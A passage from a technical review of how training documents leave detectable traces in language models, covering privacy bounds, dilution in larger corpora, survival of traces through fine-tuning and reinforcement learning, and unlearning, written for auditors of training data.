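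α × (2L² / σ²) / (n + 1 − t).

L is the largest gradient any example can produce, and σ is the size of the noise. Only the final addition of noise protects the last example, while the first example is n times better hidden. In a run of a million examples, one from the halfway point is already half as well hidden as the first, so most of the benefit comes early.

The proof relies on the fact that hiding a shift gradually, over several additions of noise, produces less total divergence than hiding it all at once. Hiding a shift of size s with one addition of noise produces a divergence of s², while spreading it equally over m additions produces m × (s/m)², or s²/m. Every later training step adds noise again, so the bound is smaller for an example with more steps after it. The bound holds even if the observer knows the order of the data, as long as the noise and the intermediate models stay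 secret.

This is a privacy guarantee, so where it applies, it limits what an auditor can learn from any test of the final model. But ordinary training of language models breaks several of its conditions. Developers don't usually add noise to their updates, and the randomness in the choice and order of data is not equivalent to that noise. The theorem also requires small enough steps, and gradients that stay within a fixed size and change smoothly as the weights change.

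Most importantly, it needs a convex loss, which is shaped like a single bowl. With a convex loss and small enough steps, an update never pushes two models further apart. A neural network's loss has many valleys and ridges, and two models on opposite sides of a ridge can move apart.

### When one early example decides the outcome

Jagielski and colleagues built a small example in which that happens. They used k-means, a method that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each point to its nearest centre and then moving each centre to the average of its points. Their points lie on a line in three clumps, around −1, 0.03 and 1, but k-means is limited to two clusters, so the middle clump has to join one of its neighbours.

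The data start with ten points from each outer clump and none from the middle, except for a single extra point at −0.01 in half the cases. Without that point, the border between the two clusters lies near 0, and when the middle clump arrives later, most of it falls to the right and joins the right-hand cluster. If the extra point is present, it joins the left-hand cluster and moves its centre to about −0.91. This shifts the border to about 0.045, so most of the middle clump falls to the left.

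Once the middle clump has joined a side, it pulls that side's centre towards itself, so more data of the same kind will not reverse the assignment. Over 200 trials, an observer who saw only the final clusters judged with 97% accuracy whether the extra point had been present, and every "yes" was correct.

The researchers placed the point exactly where the outcome could go either way, so their result proves that permanent traces are possible but is little evidence of how common they are. They leave open whether anyone could exploit the effect in a realistic task.

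### Theory since 2024

Researchers later studied how severe this can be in training with added noise. The standard method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. Its usual guarantee assumes an observer who sees every checkpoint. If the traces of early examples fade, someone who sees only the final model should learn less about those examples than that observer would.

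Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, found that evidence of an early training step need not fade away when the loss is not convex. They studied a single weight that may or may not get one deliberately chosen push at the first step. They chose the loss so that all later gradients push the weight further up if it ends up above a halfway mark, and down if it ends up below. For comparison, under a constant gradient the evidence of the first push would fade towards zero as steps accumulate. With the chosen loss, it levelled off above zero within 25 steps, and it did not fade at all when the batches were large relative to the noise.

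*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) describes a different construction, in which a specially designed loss stores evidence in the weights. At every step, the loss calculates how strongly a weight's current value suggests that the example was present, and adds the result to the weight's higher digits, which the noise does not alter. The final model then reveals as much as all the checkpoints together.

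No developer would train with a loss like that, and Annamalai left open whether ordinary losses behave similarly. Cebere and colleagues thought it unlikely that a real example could steer later updates as thoroughly as their artificial one. In their tests on image classifiers, where they chose the push but not the loss landscape, detection weakened as the gap between pushes grew.

Measurements on more realistic models also point to much less leakage. In *The Last Iterate Advantage*, Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language model with DP-SGD. They measured leakage by ε, which means that one example can change the odds of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small failure probability. In the run with the smallest batches, the guarantee against an observer with every checkpoint was ε = 26, which allows a factor of about 200 billion. Their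 test of the final model could demonstrate only ε = 2.0, a factor of about seven. A stronger test might find more, since they did not try to design the most revealing examples for a language model.

Steinke and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that gave ε = 6.0 for the same run. It assumes the loss is linear, so each use of an example adds a fixed amount to the weights while the noise keeps accumulating. Under this assumption, traces never shrink, and an early example is exactly as well hidden as a late one. The rule still predicts far less leakage than the standard guarantee, only because the observer cannot see the checkpoints. The rule held in all their realistic tests and failed only on contrived cases, including a dataset designed to make the weights store the whole history of the run.

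In theory, an early document could stay detectable in a neural network forever, although the known examples are all artificial. An auditor therefore has no particular reason to expect old data to still be detectable, but cannot assume that it must have become undetectable.

### The same model, seen by someone who knows more

Randomness in training hides a trace only from people who don't know how it turned out. In the averaging task, someone who knew all k later examples could calculate the final θ for both v and −v, and check which one matched the actual value. Jagielski and colleagues proved that with a fixed, known order of data the two results are never equal, however long training continues.

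That proof assumes exact arithmetic. At a learning rate of 0.01, the gap shrinks by 2% per step. After about 2,000 steps it would be too small to register in standard 64-bit arithmetic, and the two models would be identical in practice. Neural networks may not behave this way, because the gap between two networks' weights can grow as well as shrink.

The replay experiment described earlier suggests that enough of the gap survives for almost perfect detection, though the paper gives two different accounts of the result. The main text reports the 97% accuracy after 95 passes, with a logistic regression (a single-layer model) as the classifier. The researchers attribute the missing 3% to small, unpredictable differences in how graphics chips calculate. The figure caption describes a neural network and perfect accuracy after 45 passes. These may be separate runs, or one of the descriptions may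 be wrong.

Whether a model appears to have "forgotten" a document therefore depends on what the tester knows. In the OLMo 2 experiment, comparing the model with its twin cancelled most of the randomness, so the measured decline shows that the trace did shrink. An outside auditor with only the final weights has to find that smaller trace among the effects of data they have never seen. The developer knows the data, the order and the random seeds, and may still detect a document that the auditor can't. When a developer says that a model no longer carries any trace of some data, the auditor needs to ask what information the developer's test used.

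## How much does dilution in a larger corpus weaken the trace?

Developers usually enlarge a corpus to improve the model, but this also dilutes every dataset already in it. When a document appears several times, a larger corpus puts more unrelated text between the copies, so the model forgets more of each copy before it trains on the next. It also puts more unrelated text after the last copy. If 16 copies fall at random places in a run of 100 billion tokens, neighbouring copies are on average about 6 billion tokens apart, and about 6 billion tokens follow the last one. In a run of 500 billion tokens, both figures are about 29 billion. For a document that appears only once, the larger corpus only increases the amount of training that follows it.

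### The same texts in two corpora

The core experiment of the Hubble project tests dilution directly. Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. The smaller corpus was the first fifth of the larger. They trained each combination of model size and corpus twice, once with the inserted texts and once without. Including repeats, these texts came to about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The researchers also removed 7,540 web documents that matched an inserted text, so that a text meant to appear four times appeared exactly four times.

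For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less on nearly every measure when it trained on the larger corpus. Memorisation still rose with the number of copies, but more slowly.

Wei and colleagues also ran membership tests, though only on the models trained on 500 billion tokens, so these results don't show how much easier detection would have been in the smaller corpus. The simplest test scores each text by its log-likelihood alone, without a reference model. Its AUC for passages from little-read books and for invented biographies was:

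| Copies | Books, 8B model | Biographies, 8B model | Books, 1B model | Biographies, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The AUC of 0.54 for a single copy of a book passage is not evidence of training, because the same test gave AUCs of 0.49 to 0.55 by chance across the groups on the 8-billion-parameter model that had never trained on the passages. At 64 copies, the test separates members from non-members almost perfectly in the larger model, even though all the inserted texts together made up less than one part in 6,000 of its training data.

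A model must see more copies of a text to recite it than to assign it a slightly higher probability. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a significantly higher log-likelihood, but a test of word-for-word continuation found a difference only at 16 copies. As the corpus grows, an auditor who can only ask the model to continue a text will therefore lose the trace sooner than one who can see token probabilities.

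### How much extra data it takes

Bordt and colleagues measured dilution over a wider range, using small models and benchmark questions scattered at random through the training data. They express the amount of data as a multiple of the compute-optimal amount, roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. For their model with 124 million parameters, the compute-optimal amount is about 2.5 billion tokens.

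When this model trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of data, repeating a question 12 times raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points over questions it had never trained on. That gain in accuracy was no longer measurable when the model trained on 15 times the compute-optimal amount. Developers do train models in this range. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, reportedly used more than ten times the compute-optimal amount, and OLMo-7B used 17.5 times.

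A model of this size also forgot questions repeated 144 times, but all of those copies came in one early stretch of the run, so the result shows the effect of later training rather than wider spacing. In ordinary dilution, some copies nearly always come late in the run. If a developer scatters 144 copies at random over 10 trillion tokens, the last one comes on average about 70 billion tokens before the end.

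Larger models can offset dilution. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens, four repetitions of a question gave the 124-million-parameter model a 5-point advantage and the 1.6-billion-parameter model a 20-point advantage. They then gave each model its own compute-optimal amount of data, which grew with model size. The advantage from four repetitions was now about 6, 11, 16 and 16 points at 124 million, 350 million, 774 million and 1.6 billion parameters. The largest model gained more than the smallest even though it had trained on about 13 times as much data, so each question made up a much smaller share of its corpus.

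Hayes and colleagues found something similar with their much stronger membership test. When they trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, detection improved steadily with model size. When they increased the data in proportion to model size, the AUC showed no clear trend. It was 0.699 at 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million and 0.654 at 604 million. Tokens per parameter therefore seems a better guide to dilution than corpus size, though these results are too erratic to support a precise rule.

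### A model's limited room

Tokens per parameter should matter partly because a model can store only so much about individual documents. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding one takes 704 bits. If the trained model makes a string probable enough to encode in 100 bits, the model has stored the other 604. As the researchers added strings, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

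They then trained on real text with duplicates removed, and fitted a formula for how well a plain log-likelihood test detects members:

F1 = ½ × (1 + c₁ × σ(c₂ × (r + c₃))).

F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of members caught, and on their scale 0.5 is guessing. The ratio r is the size of the dataset divided by the model's capacity, σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, and the three constants come from the fit. (The paper prints r the other way up. With the published constants, that version would predict near-perfect detection on an infinite dataset, the opposite of what the researchers describe.)

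To check the formula, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on datasets chosen to give particular scores. On the smallest, the formula predicted 0.95 and the test scored 0.96. On a dataset nine times as large, both the prediction and the result were 0.55. A ninefold dilution therefore took this test from near-perfect to barely better than chance. The formula predicts that the test will perform at chance on models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, which includes most current models.

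That prediction applies to an average document without duplicates, tested with one weak method. The smaller Hubble model trained on about 500 tokens per parameter, and the same kind of test still identified texts with 256 copies almost without error. OLMo 2 1B had trained on thousands of tokens per parameter when Banaei and colleagues inserted their documents. On documents seen once, a plain log-likelihood test reached an AUC of 0.519, about as poor as the formula predicts. Using the twin as a reference model raised the AUC to 0.767, so the documents had left a trace that the plain test mostly missed.

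Capacity does limit how strong the average trace can be, though. In the OLMo 2 experiment, one exposure close to the end of training left a trace of 0.0221 nats per token. If all 4 trillion tokens of the main pretraining stage had left as much, the traces would add up to nearly 130 billion bits, more than 20 times the capacity that 3.6 bits per parameter implies. So the average document from that stage must have left a far weaker trace than the inserted documents did. The calculation is rough because it applies a capacity measured on random strings to natural text, but it partly fills a gap in the experiment, which could not follow documents from the first weeks of training.

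Capacity alone does not explain why larger models need fewer repetitions. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) studied this with 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some repeated far more often than others. It counted a string as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Capacity again grew in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter, so the figure depends a good deal on how the model is trained and how memorisation is measured.

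They also found that the models got better at memorising with practice. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy fell to chance and then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Larger models kept improving for longer, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. The learning rate was constant in these runs. In an ordinary run it falls over time, which counteracts this improvement.

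Practice may also explain an odd result from Hayes and colleagues, who trained 140-million-parameter models in one pass over datasets of 50,000 to 10 million texts. The AUC for detecting members peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both extremes, even though dilution alone would make members of the smallest datasets the easiest to detect. A model that has made one pass over 50,000 texts has barely begun to learn, and may not yet be good at retaining anything.

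### Small shares and sudden drops

When data makes up less than some threshold share of the corpus, a model may remember almost none of it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and asked the trained models for facts from them, such as a person's birthplace. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 25% of its training data or less, and recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. At a 20% share, recall was still close to zero after the researchers extended training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

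They explain this as a packing problem. A model with limited room does best by storing whatever lowers its average loss most per bit, and general patterns in web text come up far more often than any one person's birthplace. Below some critical share of the training data, the biographies are not worth storing. That share falls roughly as a power of the model's size.

This result can be reconciled with that of Bordt and colleagues, whose models benefited from four repetitions, because the two experiments tested different things. Gu and colleagues changed the wording and sentence order at each appearance and tested whether the model could produce the fact, whereas Bordt and colleagues repeated exact questions and needed only a shift in which answer was most probable. The biographies also contained a lot of information for such a small model. A barred dataset is unlikely to make up a fifth of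 a training corpus, so Gu and colleagues' thresholds don't carry over to an audit. Still, a model's failure to answer questions about a dataset is poor evidence that the developer never used it.

### What survives a large corpus

Repetition is the most dependable protection against dilution. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.7258 nats per token at 32. Detection rose more unevenly:

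| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.023 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.080 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.159 | 79% |

The test begins to catch most members somewhere between four and eight copies. The percentages are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, and one or two high-scoring non-members set the threshold. All the copies fell within the last 1 to 2% of the model's pretraining, and the tester had the twin as a reference, so four to eight is optimistic for copies scattered over a whole run. The log-likelihood test on the larger Hubble model, with neither advantage, needed somewhere between 16 and 64 copies for book passages.

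Repetition can also matter more than the total amount of training. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and, in a separate run, for two passes over half of it, so both runs processed the same number of tokens. The AUC was 0.620 for the single pass and 0.744 for the two passes. The arrangement of the copies may also matter, since Bordt and colleagues found the largest benefit for questions spread evenly through the run.

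The evidence on unusual documents is less clear. Hayes and colleagues found that texts with rarer words tended to be easier to recognise. In the OLMo 2 experiment, though, short and often formulaic StackExchange posts were by far the easiest, with an AUC of 0.962 against 0.718 for arXiv papers. One exposure had about the same average effect on both, but scores varied more from one arXiv paper to the next. Synthetic texts, including shuffled words and random tokens, showed more than twice the usual effect but an AUC of only 0.645, because their scores were unstable. Unusual documents may well leave a larger trace, but to detect it an auditor also needs non-members whose scores don't vary so much that they hide it.

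### One dataset, two corpora

Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 barred laboratory protocols of 2,000 tokens each, 100 million tokens in all, scattered at random through the run:

| | 100-billion-token corpus | 10-trillion-token corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols' share of the data | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Average training after a protocol | 50 billion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter, 5-billion-parameter model | 20 | 2,000 |
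| Tokens per parameter, 500-billion-parameter model | 0.2 | 20 |

If the model has 5 billion parameters in both cases, everything above suggests that the protocols will be much harder to detect in the larger corpus. But a developer with 10 trillion tokens may well train a larger model. A model with 500 billion parameters would have as many parameters per token as the small model had with the small corpus, and the hundredfold drop in the protocols' share of the corpus may then weaken the auditor's evidence much less.

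The share also doesn't reflect how often each protocol appears. The developer could fill the same 100 million tokens with about 1,560 protocols, each repeated 32 times. The share would still be 0.001%, but if the OLMo 2 results carried over, each of those protocols would leave a trace about 30 times as strong as a single exposure. Gu and colleagues saw the same trade-off with biographies. At a fixed share, models remembered more biographies when they trained on a random subset, because each one appeared more often.

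The share also doesn't show when the model trained on the protocols. If they were in a final stage of 50 billion tokens, they would make up 0.2% of that stage but still only 0.001% of the whole corpus, and far less training would follow them. The documents in the OLMo 2 experiment made up less than 0.002% of everything that model had trained on. An auditor therefore learns little from a developer's statement that some data was a negligible fraction of the corpus, unless the developer also gives the number of copies, when they appeared in training and the size of the model.

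## Do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning erase the trace?

Most of the experiments so far stopped at the end of pretraining, when a model can only continue a text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and an auditor often has only the finished assistant to test. The OLMo 2 experiment followed the inserted documents through this post-training, and 89% of their average effect remained at the end. But single documents became harder to recognise, and some newer models get far more post-training than this one did.

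### What the later stages do

Post-training usually has three stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example conversations. Like pretraining, it trains the model to predict each next token, but usually only in the assistant's turns. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward determines which of them become more probable.

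In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance against the known result of a maths problem. A common method has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer a weight:

weight = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If 4 of 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The update therefore makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

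All three stages change the weights, so they can overwrite an older trace just as further pretraining can. They can also mask it, which means the document's effect on the weights remains but is less visible in the model's outputs. A better test may still reveal a masked trace.

Banaei and colleagues took both their model and its twin through the post-training recipe that the Allen Institute had published for OLMo 2 1B. Adding up the learning rates, as in the earlier comparison with Hubble, gives a rough idea of how much overwriting to expect:

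| Stage | Training data | Updates | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, for comparison | 50 billion tokens | 23,852 | 0.89 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 861,812 examples, used twice | 13,466 | 0.20 |
| Preference optimisation | 371,767 pairs of answers | 2,905 | 0.004 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37,188 prompts | about 9,200 | 0.005 |

By this measure, post-training as a whole had less than a quarter of mid-training's overwriting power, and nearly all of that came from supervised fine-tuning. The first two post-training stages also used no weight decay. The comparison is crude because the stages differ in batch size and in what they train the model to do.

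### The OLMo 2 twins become assistants

The two models received the same post-training data in the same order, with the same random seeds. The researchers then scored the raw text of the documents, without the markers that normally surround a chat message. These are the results for the 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document had appeared once:

| After | Average effect (nats per token) | Share of the mid-training effect | Standard deviation | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
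|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.0309 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.0239 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.0343 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.0355 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

The last row describes the checkpoint corresponding to the Allen Institute's released assistant. Continuing reinforcement learning to the end of its final stage made almost no difference.

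The rise from 70% to 90% during preference optimisation is odd, because the models did not see the documents again. The researchers had searched the post-training data for overlaps and dropped the ten affected pairs. Both models also trained on the same preference data, so the effect that returned must come from a difference already in their weights after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had therefore only masked some of what it seemed to remove.

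### Why single documents became harder to recognise

The average effect fell by 11%, but the spread between pairs grew by 15%. The ratio of the average effect to the spread, which largely determines how well a test can work, dropped from 0.71 to 0.55.

Suppose four documents have effects of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 before post-training, and 0.05, −0.02, 0.04 and 0.01 afterwards. The average is 0.02 both times, but the second document now looks as if the model had never trained on it, and the fourth, which had the strongest trace, has become hard to detect.

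Similarly, for the real documents, the effects measured after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.59 with those measured before it. The correlation with the original effects was 0.34 after preference optimisation and 0.32 after reinforcement learning. A correlation of 0.32 means that the original effects account for only about a tenth of the variation in the final ones. An auditor who knows which documents were easiest to detect in the base model therefore can't assume that the same ones will be easiest to detect in the assistant.

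The detection rate at 1% false positives hardly changed, but it was so low to begin with that there was little to lose. The largest losses were among short documents:

| Documents | Average length (tokens) | AUC before post-training | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange posts | about 800 | 0.962 | 0.745 |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the model's earlier data | about 1,300 | 0.900 | 0.718 |
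| arXiv papers | about 8,700 | 0.718 | 0.737 |

StackExchange posts had been easy to detect because their scores varied so little. Post-training changes token probabilities differently in each twin, and these changes average out less over a short text. If the changes were independent from token to token, the score of an average arXiv paper would contain less than a third as much of this noise as that of an average post. Papers' scores also varied a good deal for other reasons, so a little more noise mattered less.

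The experiment did not isolate this cause. StackExchange posts also resemble the questions and answers used in post-training, and that resemblance might have disturbed their scores more. But the Wikipedia pages lost almost as much, which fits length better than style as an explanation.

Repeated documents remained detectable. The detection rate rose from 7.3% to 9.1% across nearly all the pairs in the experiment, including those whose documents the model had seen several times. Among the repeated documents, the spread shrank more than the effect did.

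### Later text can revive an older memory

Further training sometimes makes text a model memorized earlier easier to extract. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia text mixed with email addresses that each appeared once. After every tenth of the training, they prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and checked its output for addresses from the training data.

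The model did not produce some addresses at the first checkpoint after training on them but produced them at a later one. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of cases in their settings. Other addresses disappeared from the output and later returned.

The trigger was usually later text that overlapped with the address, such as another address containing the same name. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that part of the training, only 10 of 177 such addresses still emerged. For four addresses, they also repeated the intervening training with different data, seven times each. The address emerged in only about 36% of these trials, so it would not simply have appeared with time. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B showed similar trends.

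*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a similar effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. After further fine-tuning on books, the model could reproduce 2.5 to more than 15 times as much of the tested books as before.

A model that can't recite a text today may therefore still carry a trace of it. The email result needs care as evidence of training, though, because a model can assemble a plausible address from a common name and a company's domain. Borkar and colleagues counted addresses that appeared in both the output and the training data, which is different from testing members against non-members. An auditor relying on such output would also have to check how often the model produces equally plausible addresses that it never trained on.

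### When the data came in during post-training

Barred data can also enter during post-training itself. How strong a trace it leaves then depends on what the stage rewards.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured what a model encodes separately from what it reads out. A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns every token into a long list of numbers. To measure what each layer encodes, the researchers trained a simple predictor to guess the next token from those numbers. To measure how much of that information the model can already use, they applied the model's own final output step to the same numbers. They checked whether training changed either measure more for members than for non-members.

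Supervised fine-tuning increased both. The researchers also studied a membership test in which the tester uses reinforcement learning to train the suspect model further, rewarding it for reconstructing the suspect text. This worsened readout in general, by up to 0.83 nats per token in the later layers, but less for members than for non-members. At the final layer, members' advantage reached 0.18 to 0.20 nats in two sets of competition maths problems. What the model encoded did not change comparably, so such a test seems mainly to expose information that is already there.

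Ordinary reinforcement learning gave a very different result. The researchers mixed 64 maths problems into 640 training prompts for Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and held out 64 others. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning on the same problems, scoring the text of the written solutions:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a plain log-likelihood test (0.491 before training) | 0.908 after two passes | 0.494 |
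| Members' advantage in what the deep layers encode (nats) | 0.042 | 0.002 |
| Members' advantage in readout (nats) | 0.182 | 0.028 |

The reward depended only on the final answer, with a small bonus for its format, so it did not push the model towards the wording of the written solutions. The log-likelihood of those solutions fell by 0.56 nats per token, equally for members and non-members.

The model's accuracy did change. During training, the share of attempts it solved rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the member problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. With only 64 problems in each group, the gap between the groups after training is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 16 percentage points. Still, a log-likelihood test that finds nothing is poor evidence that a developer kept a set of problems out of reinforcement learning.

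The choice of reference model also matters, because the drop of 0.56 nats is about 25 times the average effect of one exposure in the OLMo 2 experiment. An auditor who compares an assistant with a base model may mostly measure how post-training changed the model's predictions on all text of that kind. Banaei and colleagues avoided this by giving the twin the same post-training, but an outside auditor must rely on similar non-members to cancel the shared shift.

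Researchers have started to develop tests for data used in reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes Self-Critique, which assumes that a model's reasoning varies less on problems for which it has earned rewards. When Shi and colleagues applied it to data from OLMo 2's preference and reinforcement learning stages, its average AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) instead examines the model's internal layers, which requires access to the weights. It detected such data better than tests based on outputs did.

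Reinforcement learning may also obscure evidence of the data used in the training stage before it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning weakened the evidence of benchmark questions used in earlier fine-tuning across the tests tried, while the models kept most of their score gains.

If a developer uses the same data in several stages, a strong signal isn't enough to tell which stage left it. Shi and colleagues tested the released OLMo 2 assistants, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, without a reference model. On pretraining text, their 14 tests averaged an AUC of 0.55. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems used in mid-training, the more effective tests averaged 0.88, and on the newer OLMo 3 assistants the AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00. These results don't establish that mid-training traces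 survive post-training almost intact, because OLMo 2 was also trained on GSM8K problems during reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not compare the assistants with the same models before post-training.

### Light and heavy retraining

How much an old trace weakens also depends on how much of the model the later training changes. Abascal, Wu and colleagues measured this with image classifiers in *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023). They trained networks on one set of labelled photographs, then fine-tuned the networks to sort pictures into other categories. The fine-tuned networks could no longer output the label "dugong", but a network that had trained on a particular photograph of a dugong assigned that photograph higher confidence for "elephant" and "platypus" than a network that had not trained on it.

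The researchers used 128 reference models to detect such shifts. The more of the network they fine-tuned, the fewer members they caught at 1% false positives:

| What fine-tuning changed | Members caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a standard test on the original network) | 60.1% |
| The last layer only | 41.5% |
| The last two layers, 34% of the weights | 26.5% |
| The last three layers, 96% of the weights | 20.6% |

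In another experiment, they retrained every layer of a different network on an unrelated task, recognising breeds of cats and dogs, and the AUC was only 0.55 afterwards. These networks had trained on each of their original photographs 100 or 200 times, so their traces started out much stronger than the trace of a document seen once.

The same researchers also tested a language model with 283 million parameters after fine-tuning a third of its weights to sort texts by topic. The AUC for detecting its pretraining text was 0.67 when the fine-tuning texts resembled the pretraining texts and 0.59 when they didn't. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that pretraining data can remain detectable even when a model no longer produces text.

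For language models, the main results on what later training does to an older trace cover quite different amounts of training:

| Later training | Model size | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Published post-training recipe | 1 billion parameters (OLMo 2) | 89% of the average effect |
| More than 40 billion further tokens of mid-training | 1 billion (OLMo 2) | at most 21% of the initial effect |
| 25,000 updates of ordinary pretraining | 7 billion (OLMo) | 13% of the gain in benchmark accuracy |
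| Fine-tuning to sort texts by topic | 283 million | AUC of 0.59 to 0.67 |

The first two rows come from the same experiment, but they exaggerate the difference between post-training and continued pretraining. The 21% is measured from just after the model saw a document, when a trace fades fastest. The 89% is measured from the end of mid-training, when most documents had already gone through that early drop. A fair comparison would start with two copies of the same finished model and train one as an assistant and the other on tens of billions of tokens of new text. No published experiment appears to have done this with inserted documents.

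The OLMo 2 recipe is also light by recent standards. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, makes three passes over 9.01 million fine-tuning examples, which is about 16 times as many examples as in the OLMo 2 run, counting repeats. It then applies several stages of reinforcement learning, starting from a checkpoint saved before the end of fine-tuning. We don't know whether 89% of an average trace would survive that much training. The effect of model size is also unknown, because the controlled experiment used only one model, which had 1 billion parameters.

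"Fine-tuning" can mean a few thousand small updates on preference pairs or a long run on new text, and the long run is much more likely to have overwritten the trace. An auditor who is told that a model has "only been fine-tuned" since it was last trained on the data in question should therefore ask for the number of updates, the learning rates and the kind of data in each later stage.

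## Does unlearning make a model look as if it never saw the data?

Retraining from scratch without the data produces a model that looks as if it never saw the data, because it never trained on it. Methods that need less compute adjust the existing model's weights, and so far they have usually left signs that an auditor with enough access can find. Either some trace of the data remains, or the model does worse on the removed texts and similar ones than a model that never trained on them would.

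Ordinary further training also weakens old traces, but only as a side effect. Unlearning targets chosen documents, which researchers call the forget set.

### The standard is a retrained model

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, define the standard for fine-tuned language models by comparing two training runs:

original model = A(θ₀, F and R, ξ)

retrained model = A(θ₀, R, ξ)

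A is the training procedure, θ₀ is the initial weights, F is the forget set, R is the rest of the data, and ξ is the random choices during training. An unlearning method starts from the original model and should produce one that behaves like the retrained model.

A model retrained without the forget set can still predict it well. If the model trained on other chemistry papers, it will predict a deleted chemistry paper fairly well. An unlearning method that makes the model predict that paper as poorly as gibberish has therefore gone too far. In *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two failures, which can occur together. Under-unlearning leaves some influence of the removed data in place, and over-unlearning damages what the model learned from data that should have stayed.

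Exact unlearning meets the standard by retraining all or part of the model. To reduce the computation this takes, a developer can split the data into shards, train a separate sub-model on each, and combine their answers. To delete a document, the developer then retrains only the sub-model for its shard, which with ten equal shards takes about a tenth of the computation of retraining everything. But the developer has to set this up before training. Wang and colleagues point out that for large pretrained models, it is often practical only for the fine-tuning data.

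Approximate unlearning changes the finished weights to bring the model close to one retrained without the data. Some methods come with a proof of how close they get, expressed as an ε like the one for training with added noise. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses membership tests to find a lower bound on ε. This bound was very small for methods with a proof, but regularly in the tens or higher for methods without one. An ε of 10 lets the odds of an outcome differ by a factor of about 22,000 between the unlearned and the retrained model. The proofs are hard to extend to deep networks, so most methods used for language models lack them.

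### How the approximate methods work

One family of unlearning methods raises the loss on the forget set. The loss is the negative log-likelihood per token, which training normally lowers. Gradient ascent takes steps in the opposite direction on the forget set, usually alternating with ordinary training steps on other data to protect the rest of the model. The loss has no upper limit, and too many ascent steps can ruin the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) uses a bounded objective to reduce that risk.

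Training on a document affects the updates that come after it. Gradient ascent on that document starts from the model's current weights, so it doesn't retrace the original training steps and cannot undo all of the document's influence.

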